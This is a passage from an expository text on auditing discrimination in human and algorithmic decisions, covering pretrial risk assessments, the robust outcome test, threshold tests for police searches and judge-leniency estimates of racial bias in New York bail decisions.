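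The same data can be used to compare the judge with the PSA acting alone, although the PSA never decided a case. Their error rates can differ only because of cases where they disagree. In the half without advice, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended bail, and records show how those people behaved. The judge also required bail from 89 people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, and how they would have behaved on one is unknown. If all 89 would have behaved well, the PSA would have avoided 89 of the judge's mistakes, and if none would have, it would have made 89 mistakes that the judge avoided. The difference between the two error rates is therefore only partially identified, within a range about 19 percentage points wide. Data from the other half narrow the range to about 15 points, because the judge required bail in only 70 such cases there.

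A range can still be enough to compare the PSA with the judge. If more than 89 of the 195 people behaved, the PSA alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge, whatever the other 89 would have done. Ben-Michael and colleagues found significantly more unnecessary bail under the PSA alone, both overall and for non-white and male defendants. The PSA alone also had a significantly higher total error rate for non-white defendants. The results for white defendants were inconclusive, so they do not establish that the PSA would treat the two groups differently.

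Ben-Michael and colleagues summarise these results as showing that the PSA alone is less accurate than the judge. But for new crimes, the data clearly favour the judge only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrong release. In the earlier version of the analysis, this threshold is 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. No weighting they tried clearly favoured the PSA.

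This method works for any rule that an auditor can apply to the recorded cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues used it on Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. They gave the model the PSA's inputs and asked it to choose between bail and release. Llama 3, too, would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did in every group.

### When the human puts group membership back

The PSA does not use race, but judges can still take it into account because they see the defendant. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows with a mathematical model that leaving group membership out of the advice can make the final decisions more unequal than including it.

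Suppose a loan officer rates how likely applicants are to repay on a 100-point scale. Among applicants with identical files, the true average is 70 in group A and 68 in group B. The officer expects 70 and 58, so the believed gap, δ, is 12 points, while the true gap, Δ, is 2. A "blind" algorithm reports one average for all these applicants, which is 69 if the groups are equally large. The officer had expected an overall average of 64, so he or she raises the ratings of both groups. But this average contains no information about the difference between the groups, so the officer still believes in a gap of 12 points.

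A group-aware algorithm reports 70 for applicants in group A and 68 for those in group B. The officer combines these figures with the earlier beliefs, and the gap becomes

(1 − w)δ + wΔ, where w = nτ²/(nτ² + 2σ²).

Here n is the number of past cases behind the advice (half from each group), σ² is the variance of individual outcomes, and τ² measures how unsure the officer was about each group's average. The officer gives the advice more weight when there is more data behind it or when the officer was less certain. With w = 0.8, the ratings are as follows.

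| | Rating of group A | Rating of group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind algorithm alone | 69 | 69 | 0 |
| Group-aware algorithm alone | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| Officer without advice | 70 | 58 | 12 |
| Officer with blind advice | 74 | 62 | 12 |
| Officer with group-aware advice | 70 | 66 | 4 |

An auditor who tested only the software would prefer the blind algorithm, but the officer's ratings are more equal and more accurate with the group-aware one.

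In this example, blind advice doesn't change the gap in ratings, but it can still widen the gap in decisions. Without advice, an officer who approves only applicants rated 72 or higher rejects everyone with this file. With blind advice, the officer approves those in group A but not those in group B. With group-aware advice, the officer again rejects both groups.

The argument holds only if the officer overestimates the gap in the data, is willing to change that belief, and cannot work out the groups' averages from the advice on other cases. If the officer believes there is no gap, group-aware advice introduces one. The data may also be wrong about the groups, for example because past discrimination affected the outcomes, and the officer would then learn that error from group-aware advice. In some settings, the law may forbid using group membership.

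Gillis and colleagues tested the idea with 1,241 people recruited online, who made 14,248 guesses about how well others had done on a maths test. The test-takers were 207 men and 189 women from an earlier study. Each participant saw up to 12 profiles listing a test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar test-takers, which stood in for the algorithm. The researchers randomly varied whether that average covered everyone, people of the same age range, or people of the same age range and education, and whether it combined men and women or covered only the test-taker's own gender. Participants earned more for accurate guesses.

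Women had done better on the test than men. After weighting the profiles to match all the test-takers, Gillis and colleagues found that participants who saw a combined average guessed lower scores for women than for men, whichever of the three they saw. When participants saw separate averages for men and women, the difference was indistinguishable from zero, as the model predicts.

When men and women had similar ages and education, participants who saw combined averages rated them about equally. Separate averages led participants to rate the women higher, which was more accurate but increased the gap. So participants were not prejudiced against women with the same profile as men. Their lower average guesses for women in the weighted results came from misunderstanding how education and age relate to maths scores for each gender (fewer of the women had a four-year degree).

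The blind advice did better in this experiment if bias means unequal treatment of identical records, but the group-aware advice did better if the standard is accurate average estimates for each gender. Gillis and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and guessing a test score for a small payment is very different from deciding on a loan. Still, the experiment supports their general point that testing the software alone isn't enough to determine which version will produce fairer decisions.

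### How people respond to risk scores by race

Green and Chen asked whether people give an algorithm's risk assessment the same weight for Black and white defendants. In the pretrial part of their study, 1,156 participants each estimated the risk that 40 defendants would be arrested again or miss court. The defendants were real people whom courts had released, so the outcomes were known. Participants saw each defendant's race, which the risk assessment did not use. One group worked without the assessment, and five groups saw it presented in different ways.

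For each estimate, Green and Chen calculated

influence = (p − b)/(r − b),

where p is the participant's estimate, b is the average estimate for that defendant by people without the assessment, and r is the assessment's figure. An influence of 0 means that the participant ignored the assessment, and 1 means that they adopted it.

When participants simply saw the assessment next to the profile, and its figure was higher than people's own estimates, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. At these rates, if people would put a defendant's risk at 30% and the assessment put it at 50%, the estimate would rise to 40% for a Black defendant but only to about 32% for a white one. When the assessment was lower than people's own estimates, it had more influence for white defendants under every form of presentation, but the differences were smaller and mostly not significant.

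The experiment randomized who saw the assessment, but not the defendants' race. Two-thirds of the Black defendants in the sample had been arrested before, compared with 38% of the white defendants. Participants may have found a high score more believable when the defendant had a long record, regardless of race. The racial gap in the assessment's influence is therefore weaker evidence of unequal treatment than a gap in callbacks between matched applications. Showing participants the same profile and score but varying the defendant's race would separate the two explanations.

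The comparison between forms of presentation doesn't have this problem, since all participants judged defendants from the same pool of 300. When participants saw the assessment next to the profile, their departures from it were on average 2.3 percentage points less favourable to Black defendants than to white ones. This gap was 0.6 points among participants who had to make their own estimate before seeing the assessment, and 4.1 points among those who learned the true outcome after each estimate. Requiring a first estimate also produced the most accurate predictions, although they were still less accurate than the assessment alone.

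Green and Chen's results are compatible with the null result in Dane County. Their participants were lay people estimating risks, while the trial recorded judges' decisions. The trial also could not have detected an effect as small as 2 or 3 percentage points.

### Announced scores, learning and few judges

The cancellation requires random assignment, which makes the two halves of a trial alike on average at the start. It also requires the advice to affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this second condition single-blindness, because it holds if defendants don't know whether the judge saw the advice.

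In Dane County, however, defendants could hear about the advice. Associated Press (2019) described a hearing at which Court Commissioner Brian Asmus called the case "a close call" and told the defendant that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". Hearing this might lead a defendant to try harder to stay out of trouble, or it might make no difference. If it does change behaviour, the share of people who would behave is no longer the same in both halves of the experiment, so it doesn't cancel when the auditor compares them. The invented counts of 190 and 170 wrong releases could arise even if the judge released exactly the same people with and without advice, if hearing about the assessment led 20 of them to behave. The auditor would then credit the judge with 40 better decisions, although no decision had changed.

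Other conditions of release could cause the same problem. Judges in Dane County can add drug testing, monitoring or an order to stay away from someone, which the analysis leaves out. If seeing a high score makes a judge add monitoring to a signature bond, the advice can affect the defendant's behaviour without changing the recorded choice between bond and bail.

Decision-makers also learn from the algorithm's advice. A judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases may start to weigh criminal history as it does, and do the same in the other half. Comparing the two halves would then miss the part of the effect that they share. Green and Chen saw signs of this learning within 40 cases. Participants who made a first estimate before seeing each assessment got better at those first estimates, and did better on them than people who never saw an assessment. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that advice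 in one case does not affect decisions in others. They restrict the analysis to first arrests to make this more plausible, but a judge could still learn across defendants.

An auditor could instead assign whole courtrooms or judges to work with or without advice, which would keep the two conditions apart. This would take many more judges than one county has. The number of judges also limits what the existing trial can establish. Further cases from the same courtroom would provide more information about its judges, but none about judges elsewhere.

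The effect of the advice may also change after a trial ends. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence from Virginia that the influence of risk assessments on sentencing fell over time. Dane County planned to print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020, which would leave no comparison group for measuring later changes in how judges use it.

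## Outcome tests on ordinary records

Most auditors can't randomise, and a regulator investigating a lender usually has only the lender's ordinary records, which show who applied, whom the officers approved and which borrowers defaulted. A benchmark test uses these records to compare approval rates between groups, with or without adjusting for applicants' recorded features. An outcome test instead compares what happened after approval, such as how often borrowers from each group defaulted.

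### Becker's idea

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test with lending in mind. Suppose loan officers accept a default risk of up to 20% from group A but only up to 10% from group B. Approved borrowers in group B should then default less often than those in group A. Becker reasoned that if group B's borrowers do default less often, officers may have held them to a higher standard.

In policing, a search is the unfavourable decision, so the comparison is reversed. If searches of Black drivers turn up drugs or weapons less often than searches of white drivers, police may be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence. According to *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025), the outcome test is now one of the most popular ways to detect discrimination, and researchers have also applied it to hiring, publishing and elections.

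The bar is a limit on R, the probability of a bad outcome given everything the decision-maker could see. An officer's private information affects which applicants fall on each side of the bar but doesn't move the bar, so the test can cope with unrecorded information about risk. In the earlier example of a missing document, approval rates are 80% in group A and 70% in group B, so a benchmark test would wrongly suggest discrimination. But if applicants whom the document doesn't flag default 10% of the time in both groups, so do approved borrowers, and the outcome test correctly gives no sign of a double standard, even if the auditor doesn't know the document exists.

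The test also avoids the selective labels problem, because it uses outcomes only for people the officers approved. But it can't distinguish prejudiced officers from those with mistaken beliefs, such as officers who trust a model that overstates group B's risk.

### Infra-marginality

Becker's argument is about the riskiest person the officers were willing to approve in each group. But the auditor sees the average default rate of everyone they approved, which also depends on how much safer the other borrowers were.

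Gaebler and Goel illustrate the problem with a bank that lends to anyone who is at least 50% likely to repay, whatever their group. In one group, 71% of borrowers repay, and in the other, 64% do. The first group has more applicants far above the 50% cutoff. An outcome test would wrongly suggest that the bank had held this group to a higher standard. Economists call the problem infra-marginality, because the difference in repayment rates comes from people who were not at the margin.

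The error can be large. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which every white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and every Black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance. If police apply the same threshold to both groups and search anyone with at least a 10% chance, they will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers.

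One response to infra-marginality is to argue that the average search is as productive as the marginal one. *Outcome Tests*, a set of lecture slides by Canay, explains a 2001 model by Knowles, Persico and Todd in which drivers react to the police. If one type of driver carried drugs more often than others, officers would search that type more, and those drivers would then carry less. This continues until, within each race, every type of driver is equally likely to be carrying drugs, so average and marginal searches are equally productive. Knowles and colleagues found that searches of Black and white motorists succeeded equally often, although police searched Black motorists more. Under their model, this meant that the police were not prejudiced.

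The model makes the strong assumption that drivers know how likely the police are to search someone like them. The model is even less plausible for loans, since applicants can't easily change their risk of default in response to approval rates. Canay adds that the result also fails if an officer's threshold for searching depends on traits other than race and those traits are distributed differently in the two groups.

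### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues try to estimate the search threshold itself. Their threshold test assumes that an officer judges each stopped driver's probability of carrying contraband and searches the driver if it exceeds a threshold, which may depend on the driver's race and the police department. It also assumes that these probabilities vary between drivers according to a beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve. They then estimate the curves and thresholds that best explain how often each department searches drivers of each race and how often those searches find contraband.

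Many combinations of search thresholds and risk distributions fit the same records equally well. In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, police search 71% of group 1 and 64% of group 2, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of these searches. These figures could arise if police search people in group 1 when the probability that they carry contraband is at least 30%, but require 35% for group 2, which would discriminate against group 1. With differently shaped risk distributions, the same figures could arise from thresholds of 30% for group 1 and 25% for group 2, which would discriminate against group 2.

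Each combination of race and department has three unknowns (the average risk, its spread and the threshold) but only two observed rates. With four racial groups and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. Simoiu and colleagues reduce the unknowns to 606 by assuming that the average and spread of risk each combine one effect for race with one for the department. The gap in average risk between Black and white drivers, measured in log-odds, must therefore be the same in every department. The thresholds can still vary freely, apart from a statistical adjustment that pulls unusual estimates towards the average.

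They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

Search success rates for white and Black drivers differ by only 3 percentage points, but the estimated threshold for searching white drivers is about twice the threshold for Black drivers. On these estimates, police searched Black and Hispanic drivers on much weaker evidence than they required for white drivers. For Asian drivers, the outcome test suggests discrimination and the threshold test does not.

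The two methods give conflicting results for Black drivers in Raleigh. Police searched 4% of Black drivers, and 16% of those searches succeeded, compared with 2% and 13% for white drivers. An outcome test would suggest discrimination against white drivers. The threshold test gives a threshold of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. Under its model, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often because more Black drivers were obviously carrying something. Simoiu and colleagues found some support for this in the records. Searches made because an officer had seen suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of Black drivers as in stops of white drivers, and 52% of such searches succeeded.

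The lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers persisted when the researchers split the data by year, time of day, age or gender, and in simulations where officers' thresholds varied randomly from stop to stop. To check for false positives, the researchers replaced race with the day of the week or the season, and found only small differences. But the estimates were less stable than their narrow intervals suggest. With only searches based on probable cause, the estimated thresholds were 40% for white drivers, 8% for Black drivers and 21% for Hispanic drivers. Some increase is natural because the law requires stronger evidence for these searches, but the threshold for white drivers more than doubled while the one for Black drivers hardly changed. The records also don't show what officers suspected. If officers suspected more serious crimes when they searched Black drivers, a lower threshold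 might be legitimate.

*A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) applied the method across the United States, and *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) made the calculation faster. Goel, who helped develop the test, now criticises it. He and Gaebler point out that its estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't identify them.

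*The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (Yuan and Ye, 2026) provides recent evidence of the problem. Yuan and Ye used police stops in New York City around dusk, when the same clock time can be light or dark depending on the season. Officers find it harder to see a person's race in the dark, but the share of people carrying contraband should not change abruptly. When Yuan and Ye fitted the threshold test separately to stops in daylight and darkness, it gave very different risk distributions for the same racial group. They propose a version that forces the two distributions to be equal and requires thresholds to be no higher in the dark. In simulations, this version identified more of the precincts with biased thresholds than the original did, but estimated the thresholds less accurately. Yuan and Ye blame the original's flexibility, which they say lets it overfit. Because they generated the simulated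 data from their own assumptions, the results are weak evidence that the new version would do better on real stops.

### Requiring two tests to agree

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler solution, which they call the robust outcome test. It indicates discrimination against group B only if the officers approve a smaller share of group B and its approved borrowers also default less often:

Members of group B receive the decision D = 1 less often than members of group A, and among those who receive it, the outcome Y = 1 is also less common in group B.

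If only one of these holds, the result is inconclusive. In the example with repayment rates of 71% and 64%, the group that repays more often also gets more loans, so the robust test correctly does not find discrimination.

Requiring agreement would not help if both tests could be wrong in the same direction. Gaebler and Goel prove that this can't happen under an assumption called the monotone likelihood ratio property. Let f_A(r) and f_B(r) describe how common each level of risk r is among applicants in the two groups. The assumption is that the ratio

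f_B(r)/f_A(r)

only rises or only falls as r increases (it may also stay level). Put differently, if an auditor lined up all the applicants from safest to riskiest, group B's share of them would change in only one direction along the line.

The assumption implies that one group is safer than the other, meaning that a larger share of it falls below any given limit on risk. Among people below the limit, that group also has the lower average risk.

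The proof shows that if officers do not hold group B to a stricter limit, the two tests can't both indicate discrimination against B.

- If B is the safer group, at least as many of its members as of A's would qualify under the same limit. A looser limit for B could only add to them. Group B's approval rate therefore can't be lower than A's, and the benchmark test doesn't point to discrimination against B.
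- If B is the riskier group, its approved members would default at least as often as A's under the same limit. A looser limit for B would let in still riskier people. Group B's default rate therefore can't be lower than A's, and the outcome test doesn't point to discrimination against B.

So if both tests point to discrimination against B, the officers must have applied a stricter limit to B. The auditor needs only each applicant's group, the decision and the outcome of each loan, and doesn't need to know which group is safer.

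### When one group's risk is easier to read

The guarantee can fail if officers can distinguish good and bad risks more easily in one group. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) give an example in which a bank again lends to everyone at least 50% likely to repay. It approves 50% of one group and 38% of the other, and the repayment rates among borrowers are 62% and 67%, respectively. The second group is approved less often and its borrowers repay more often, so the robust test indicates discrimination where there is none.

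In this example, the second group's risks are more spread out. It has more applicants who are clearly bad risks, which lowers its approval rate, and more who are clearly good risks, which raises its repayment rate. This group's share of applicants falls and then rises as risk increases, which violates the assumption.

Simoiu and colleagues constructed two scenarios with different sets of police thresholds. In both, police search group 1 more often and find contraband less often, so the robust test indicates discrimination against group 1. That conclusion is correct in the first scenario, where the likelihood ratio condition holds, but wrong in the second, where the condition fails and police actually discriminate against group 2. Simoiu and colleagues called the second scenario "quite ordinary". They suggest, for example, that innocent people who expect unfair treatment may act nervously,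 which makes them harder to tell apart from guilty people.

Gaebler and Goel argue that real data violate the robust test's assumption only mildly. They estimated individual risks in four datasets covering online loans, pretrial defendants, police stops in New York and law students taking the bar exam. In each, the smaller group's share changed mostly in one direction as risk increased. They then simulated decisions with many combinations of thresholds for the two groups. When the robust test indicated discrimination, it almost always identified the correct group as the target, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that had been favoured.

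This evidence is reassuring but incomplete, because the researchers could estimate risk only from recorded features, and they could train their loan model only on people who had received loans. The assumption concerns risk as the decision-maker saw it. If a loan officer can judge group A's explanations in an interview but not group B's, the recorded features may satisfy the assumption while the officer's assessments violate it.

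The test can also miss discrimination when average risk differs a lot between the groups. A safer group will usually be approved more often and default less often, even if officers hold it to a somewhat higher standard, so the result is inconclusive. In the simulations based on the bar exam, where the gap between groups was especially large, the test produced a clear finding only when discrimination was severe.

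### Decisions that follow a smooth curve

So far, the officers have approved everyone below a fixed risk and nobody above it. Real officers are less consistent. Gaebler and Goel extend the proof to decisions in which the chance of approval falls gradually as risk rises, for example along the curve

Pr(D = 1 | R = r, G = g) = 1/(1 + exp(λ(r − t_g))).

Here t_g is the risk at which a member of group g has a 50% chance of approval, and λ measures how sharply officers respond to risk. As λ grows, the curve approaches a fixed cut-off. If λ is 20 and t is 0.20 for group A and 0.15 for group B, an applicant with a 20% risk of default has a 50% chance of approval in group A but a 27% chance in group B.

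Under the extended result, if the robust test indicates discrimination against group B, then B's members are no more likely to be approved than equally risky members of A at any level of risk, and less likely at some levels. The result requires the original condition on risks and a similar condition on the two approval curves. The second condition holds if officers are about equally sensitive to risk in both groups. The curves may combine the decisions of many officers, so the auditor doesn't have to assume that they all use the same threshold.

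Unequal sensitivity can make an ordinary outcome test misleading. Suppose each group has 800 applicants without a flag, of whom 10% would default, and 200 flagged applicants, of whom 40% would. Officers read group A's files perfectly and approve only the 800 without a flag. They misread many of group B's files and approve 640 of the unflagged applicants and 60 of the flagged ones. Group B's borrowers then default 12.6% of the time, compared with 10% in group A. On the outcome test, officers appear lenient towards group B, although they refuse 160 of its unflagged applicants. The robust test is inconclusive because group B also has fewer approvals.

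### Police searches in California

Gaebler and Goel applied the robust test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California law enforcement agencies made in 2022. They left out stops that officers made because they knew the person had an arrest warrant or was on probation or parole. For each agency, they compared across races how often officers searched people and how often those searches found contraband.

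The robust test indicated that 33 of the 56 agencies discriminated against Black people and 32 against Hispanic people. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. By contrast, the ordinary outcome test indicated that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people relative to Black people. Gaebler and Goel consider this implausible given earlier research, and take it as a sign that infra-marginality distorts the ordinary test.

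If both differences were due only to chance, about a quarter of the agencies (14 of the 56) would show more searches and fewer finds for Black people. The actual number is more than twice that, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern. Chance could still explain the result for an agency with few searches. An auditor who wants to accuse one agency should test each difference separately and rely on the weaker of the two results.

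The researchers couldn't check the likelihood ratio condition in California, because officers recorded many details only when they searched someone. The robust test also doesn't measure how much the standards differed. A lower standard for searching one group isn't necessarily a reaction to race. Gaebler and Goel describe officers who search more readily in neighbourhoods with many minority residents but treat everyone within a neighbourhood alike. Under their test, the resulting difference in standards would count as discrimination.

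### Random refusals

In the lender example, an outcome test would miss the double standard described earlier. Officers reject 100 of group B's 800 unflagged applicants at random, although these people are as creditworthy as the 700 they approve. Borrowers in both groups therefore default 10% of the time, the same rate as when officers base their decisions only on the missing document.

The reason is visible in the formula for a group's default rate after approval:

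Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1) = Σ r × d(r) × f(r) / Σ d(r) × f(r), summed over levels of risk r,

where d(r) is the chance of approval at that risk. Rejecting one in eight people at random multiplies every d(r) by 7/8. The factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. It would also cancel if officers rejected nine out of ten. An outcome test can reveal a higher bar, but not arbitrary refusals of people who clear it.

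The next table adds a version of the double standard in which officers reject the 100 riskiest unflagged applicants in group B, 20% of whom would default. The assumptions are that 40% of flagged applicants would default and that, under unequal misreading, everyone has a 10% risk of default. Group A comes first in each pair of figures.

| | Approved per 1,000 | Default rate if approved | Robust test | Default rate if the rejected had got loans |
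|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing document | 800, 700 | 10%, 10% | Inconclusive | 40%, 40% |
| Double standard, random refusals | 800, 700 | 10%, 10% | Inconclusive | 40%, 30% |
| Double standard, higher bar | 800, 700 | 10%, 8.6% | Discrimination against B | 40%, 33% |
| Unequal misreading | 800, 700 | 10%, 10% | Inconclusive | 10%, 10% |

The robust test gives the same result in three of the four cases, although group B loses about 100 loans to unequal treatment in two of them. Even the higher bar would be hard to detect. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the difference between 10% and 8.6% is smaller than its standard error, and the lender would need nearly 9,000 applicants in total for the difference to reach two standard errors.

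The robust test can detect random refusals if the group subjected to them already has a lower risk of default. Suppose equal treatment would lead to approval for 85% of group B and 80% of group A, with default rates of 8% and 10%. If officers then refuse one in eight of group B's qualified applicants at random, its approval rate drops to 74% while its default rate stays at 8%. Both tests now correctly indicate discrimination, but this result depends on a difference in risk between the groups that is unrelated to the officers' behavior.

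The last column of the table would distinguish the random refusals from the missing document, because group B's default rate is lower when the rejected include good applicants. A lender can't see that column, but some organisations have similar data. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examines the machine-learning conference ICLR, which publishes rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Reviewers score each paper, and a senior researcher called an area chair makes the final decision, much as a loan officer does after seeing a model's score. Among 10,416 borderline papers, those without an author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower than other papers with the same scores.

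If area chairs had held these papers to a higher standard, both the accepted and the rejected ones should have done better afterwards than comparable papers from prestigious institutions. Ibrahim and colleagues compared citations, measures of originality and, for rejected papers, where they eventually appeared. After correcting for the number of tests, none of their 27 comparisons by prestige, country and gender showed the difference that a higher standard would produce. This result is weaker evidence against arbitrary refusals than against a higher standard. About 53% of the borderline papers were rejected, so a gap of 1.6 points would add only about 3 good papers to every 100 rejected ones, barely changing their average success.

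The acceptance gap was 3.4 points among papers whose authors had posted a version online before the decision, and 0.2 points among the rest. Reviewing is meant to be anonymous, but an area chair could have found out who wrote the posted papers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that area chairs may have used prestige as a clue to quality. If the clue is accurate, the weakest accepted papers from both groups will be equally good, and an outcome test may find no bias. Likewise, if a loan officer correctly used group membership to predict default, the test would not show bias, even though applicants with identical files would get different decisions.

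## Comparing randomly assigned decision-makers

An outcome test misses random refusals because it has no outcomes for the people refused. Some courts accidentally provide part of this missing evidence by assigning cases to judges by rota, which gives each judge a comparable mix of defendants. Economists call this quasi-random assignment. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict colleague would have jailed, and their later behaviour is evidence about the people the strict judge did jail. Unlike the comparison of grant rates in the asylum study, this evidence can reveal a bias that all the judges share.

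### One missing number for each group

Arnold and colleagues applied this idea to 595,186 bail cases that 268 New York City judges heard between November 2008 and November 2013. Hearings usually lasted a few minutes. The judge saw the charge, the defendant's criminal record and a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist, so the judges decided with simple algorithmic advice. Here D = 1 means the defendant went free before trial, and Y = 1 means the defendant, if released, would miss court or be arrested again.

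In symbols, their measure of bias, the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, is

Δ = (1 − μ)Δ₀ + μΔ₁,

where Δ₀ is the gap among defendants who would behave if released, Δ₁ is the gap among those who would not, and μ is the share of all defendants who would not.

Nobody knows which of the jailed defendants would have behaved, but the calculation needs only totals. For each group,

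Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0) = Pr(D = 1, Y = 0) / Pr(Y = 0).

Court records contain the numerator, which is the share of the group that went free and behaved. The denominator is the share that would behave if judges released everyone, or one minus the group's average risk. The same gap could not be measured in the Dane County trial because this share was unknown. Because of the rota, average risk within each racial group is the same for every judge. Besides the court records, calculating Δ for all 268 judges therefore requires only two numbers, the average risk among white defendants and the average risk among Black defendants.

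The citywide totals show how this works. The estimates of average risk in the fourth and fifth rows come from an extrapolation explained below.

| Per 100 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.7 | 69.5 |
| Released and behaved | 56.3 | 46.4 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 20.4 | 23.1 |
| Would behave if released (estimate) | 65.4 | 56.4 |
| Would commit misconduct if released (estimate) | 34.6 | 43.6 |
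| Release rate among those who would behave | 86.1% | 82.3% |
| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 59.0% | 53.0% |

The gap in release rates is 3.8 percentage points among defendants who would behave and 6.0 points among those who would not. About 39% of all defendants are in the second group, so Δ is about 4.7 points. The raw gap is 7.2 points, and the rest of it comes from the difference in average risk.

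### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If one judge released every defendant, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the average risk. No New York judge does this, but some come fairly close. Arnold and colleagues plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, separately for white and Black defendants. Misconduct tends to be more common among people released by more lenient judges, as expected if those judges accept riskier defendants. The researchers fit a line or curve through the points and use its value at a release rate of 100% to estimate the average risk.

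| How they extrapolate | Average risk, white | Average risk, Black | Resulting Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through all judges | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Line that relies mainly on the most lenient judges | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

These values of Δ come from comparing defendants at the same court and time, which also reduces the raw gap to 6.8 points. Arnold and colleagues prefer the last method because it is the most flexible and gives the lowest estimate of discrimination.

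The researchers tested the extrapolation on a quantity they could check, the average misconduct predicted by a statistical model. The model uses recorded features, so it can make a prediction for every defendant, including those in jail. The researchers extrapolated the average prediction from released defendants only, then compared it with the actual average prediction for all defendants. The extrapolation was accurate for Black defendants but narrowly missed for white defendants.

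An auditor who distrusts extrapolation can still put bounds on Δ. Judges who release 90% of defendants leave only a tenth of outcomes unknown. Even with the least favourable assumptions about that tenth, Δ is between about 4 and 7 points. With a release rate of 80%, the range is about 2 to 9 points. If the white average of 34.6% is right, Black defendants' average risk would have to be 51.6% for Δ to be zero. That 17-point difference between the groups would be nearly twice the largest estimate.

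### What the New York judges did

By the preferred method, Δ is 62% of the gap in release rates. Arnold and colleagues estimate that 87% of the judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants with the same potential. The gap varied between judges, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, but judges with a large gap in the first half of their cases usually had one in the second half too. The gap was smaller among newly appointed judges, lenient judges and those who saw a larger share of Black defendants. To close it, judges would have had to release about 2,600 more Black defendants each year, or jail that many more white ones.

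The result depends on choosing the right outcome. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, but the main analysis also counts new arrests. Counting only missed court dates gives similar results. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, new arrests overstate Black defendants' misconduct, and the true gap is larger than the estimate. The measure also takes differences in misconduct as given, even if discrimination in policing, housing or employment caused them.

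A more technical weakness is that the rota makes judges comparable only within a given court and period, so the researchers have to adjust for both. They assume that a given court or period shifts every judge's rates by the same amount. When they let these shifts differ between judges over time, the estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero.

A court administrator who only wants to know which judges to review may not need the extrapolation, because the judges with the largest raw gaps mostly also had the largest Δ. In simulations, correcting the fifth of judges with the highest estimated Δ reduced the average gap by 36%, and selecting judges by their raw gaps worked about as well. But correcting every judge's raw gap would go too far, leaving white defendants with release rates nearly 2 percentage points lower than Black defendants with the same potential.

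### Separating racial bias from statistical discrimination

A positive Δ doesn't show why judges release one group less often. To investigate this, Arnold and colleagues add a model of how judges decide. Each judge sees a noisy signal of the defendant's misconduct potential, combines it with the average risk among defendants of the same race, and releases anyone whose estimated risk is below a limit. The researchers call it racial bias if the limit differs by race, whether because of hostility or because of mistaken beliefs that have the same effect, and statistical discrimination if the limit is the same but the groups differ in average risk or in how precise the signals are.

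The data alone can't separate these causes because the model has more unknowns than there are observed rates. Each judge has two observed rates per group, the release rate and the misconduct rate among those released. The model has two unknowns for each judge and group, the limit and the precision of the signal, plus the group's average risk. Arnold and colleagues therefore assume that limits and precision follow particular kinds of bell-shaped distribution across judges, and find the version of the model that best reproduces the overall pattern of rates.

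Under these assumptions, the risk of misconduct was 65.1% for marginal white defendants and 57.6% for marginal Black defendants, so judges accepted more risk from white defendants. The difference is about twice its standard error. Black defendants also had a higher average risk, which widened the gap in release rates, while their less precise risk signals narrowed it.

The estimates suggest that removing racial bias alone would not equalise release rates among people with the same potential. In the model, Δ starts at 4.7 points. If judges released more Black defendants until both groups faced the same limit on risk, Δ would fall to −4.2, so white defendants would be released less often than Black defendants with the same potential. If they reached the same limit by releasing fewer white defendants, Δ would fall to −0.6. Making the signals equally precise as well would leave a gap of 3.9 or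 6.2 points against Black defendants, depending on which group's decisions and signals changed.

### Measuring an algorithm in the same way

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) applied the same measure to software. They trained a machine-learning model on New York bail cases without using defendants' race as an input, and set it to recommend release for 73% of defendants, the same share that judges released. It recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. This difference accounted for 77% of the total racial gap in its recommendations. A simpler model, inspired by a widely used risk assessment, had a similar gap.

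The 8 points are nearly twice the 4.2 points that the later study found for judges. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate analyses, but it is a reason not to assume that a tool is fairer than judges just because it doesn't use race.

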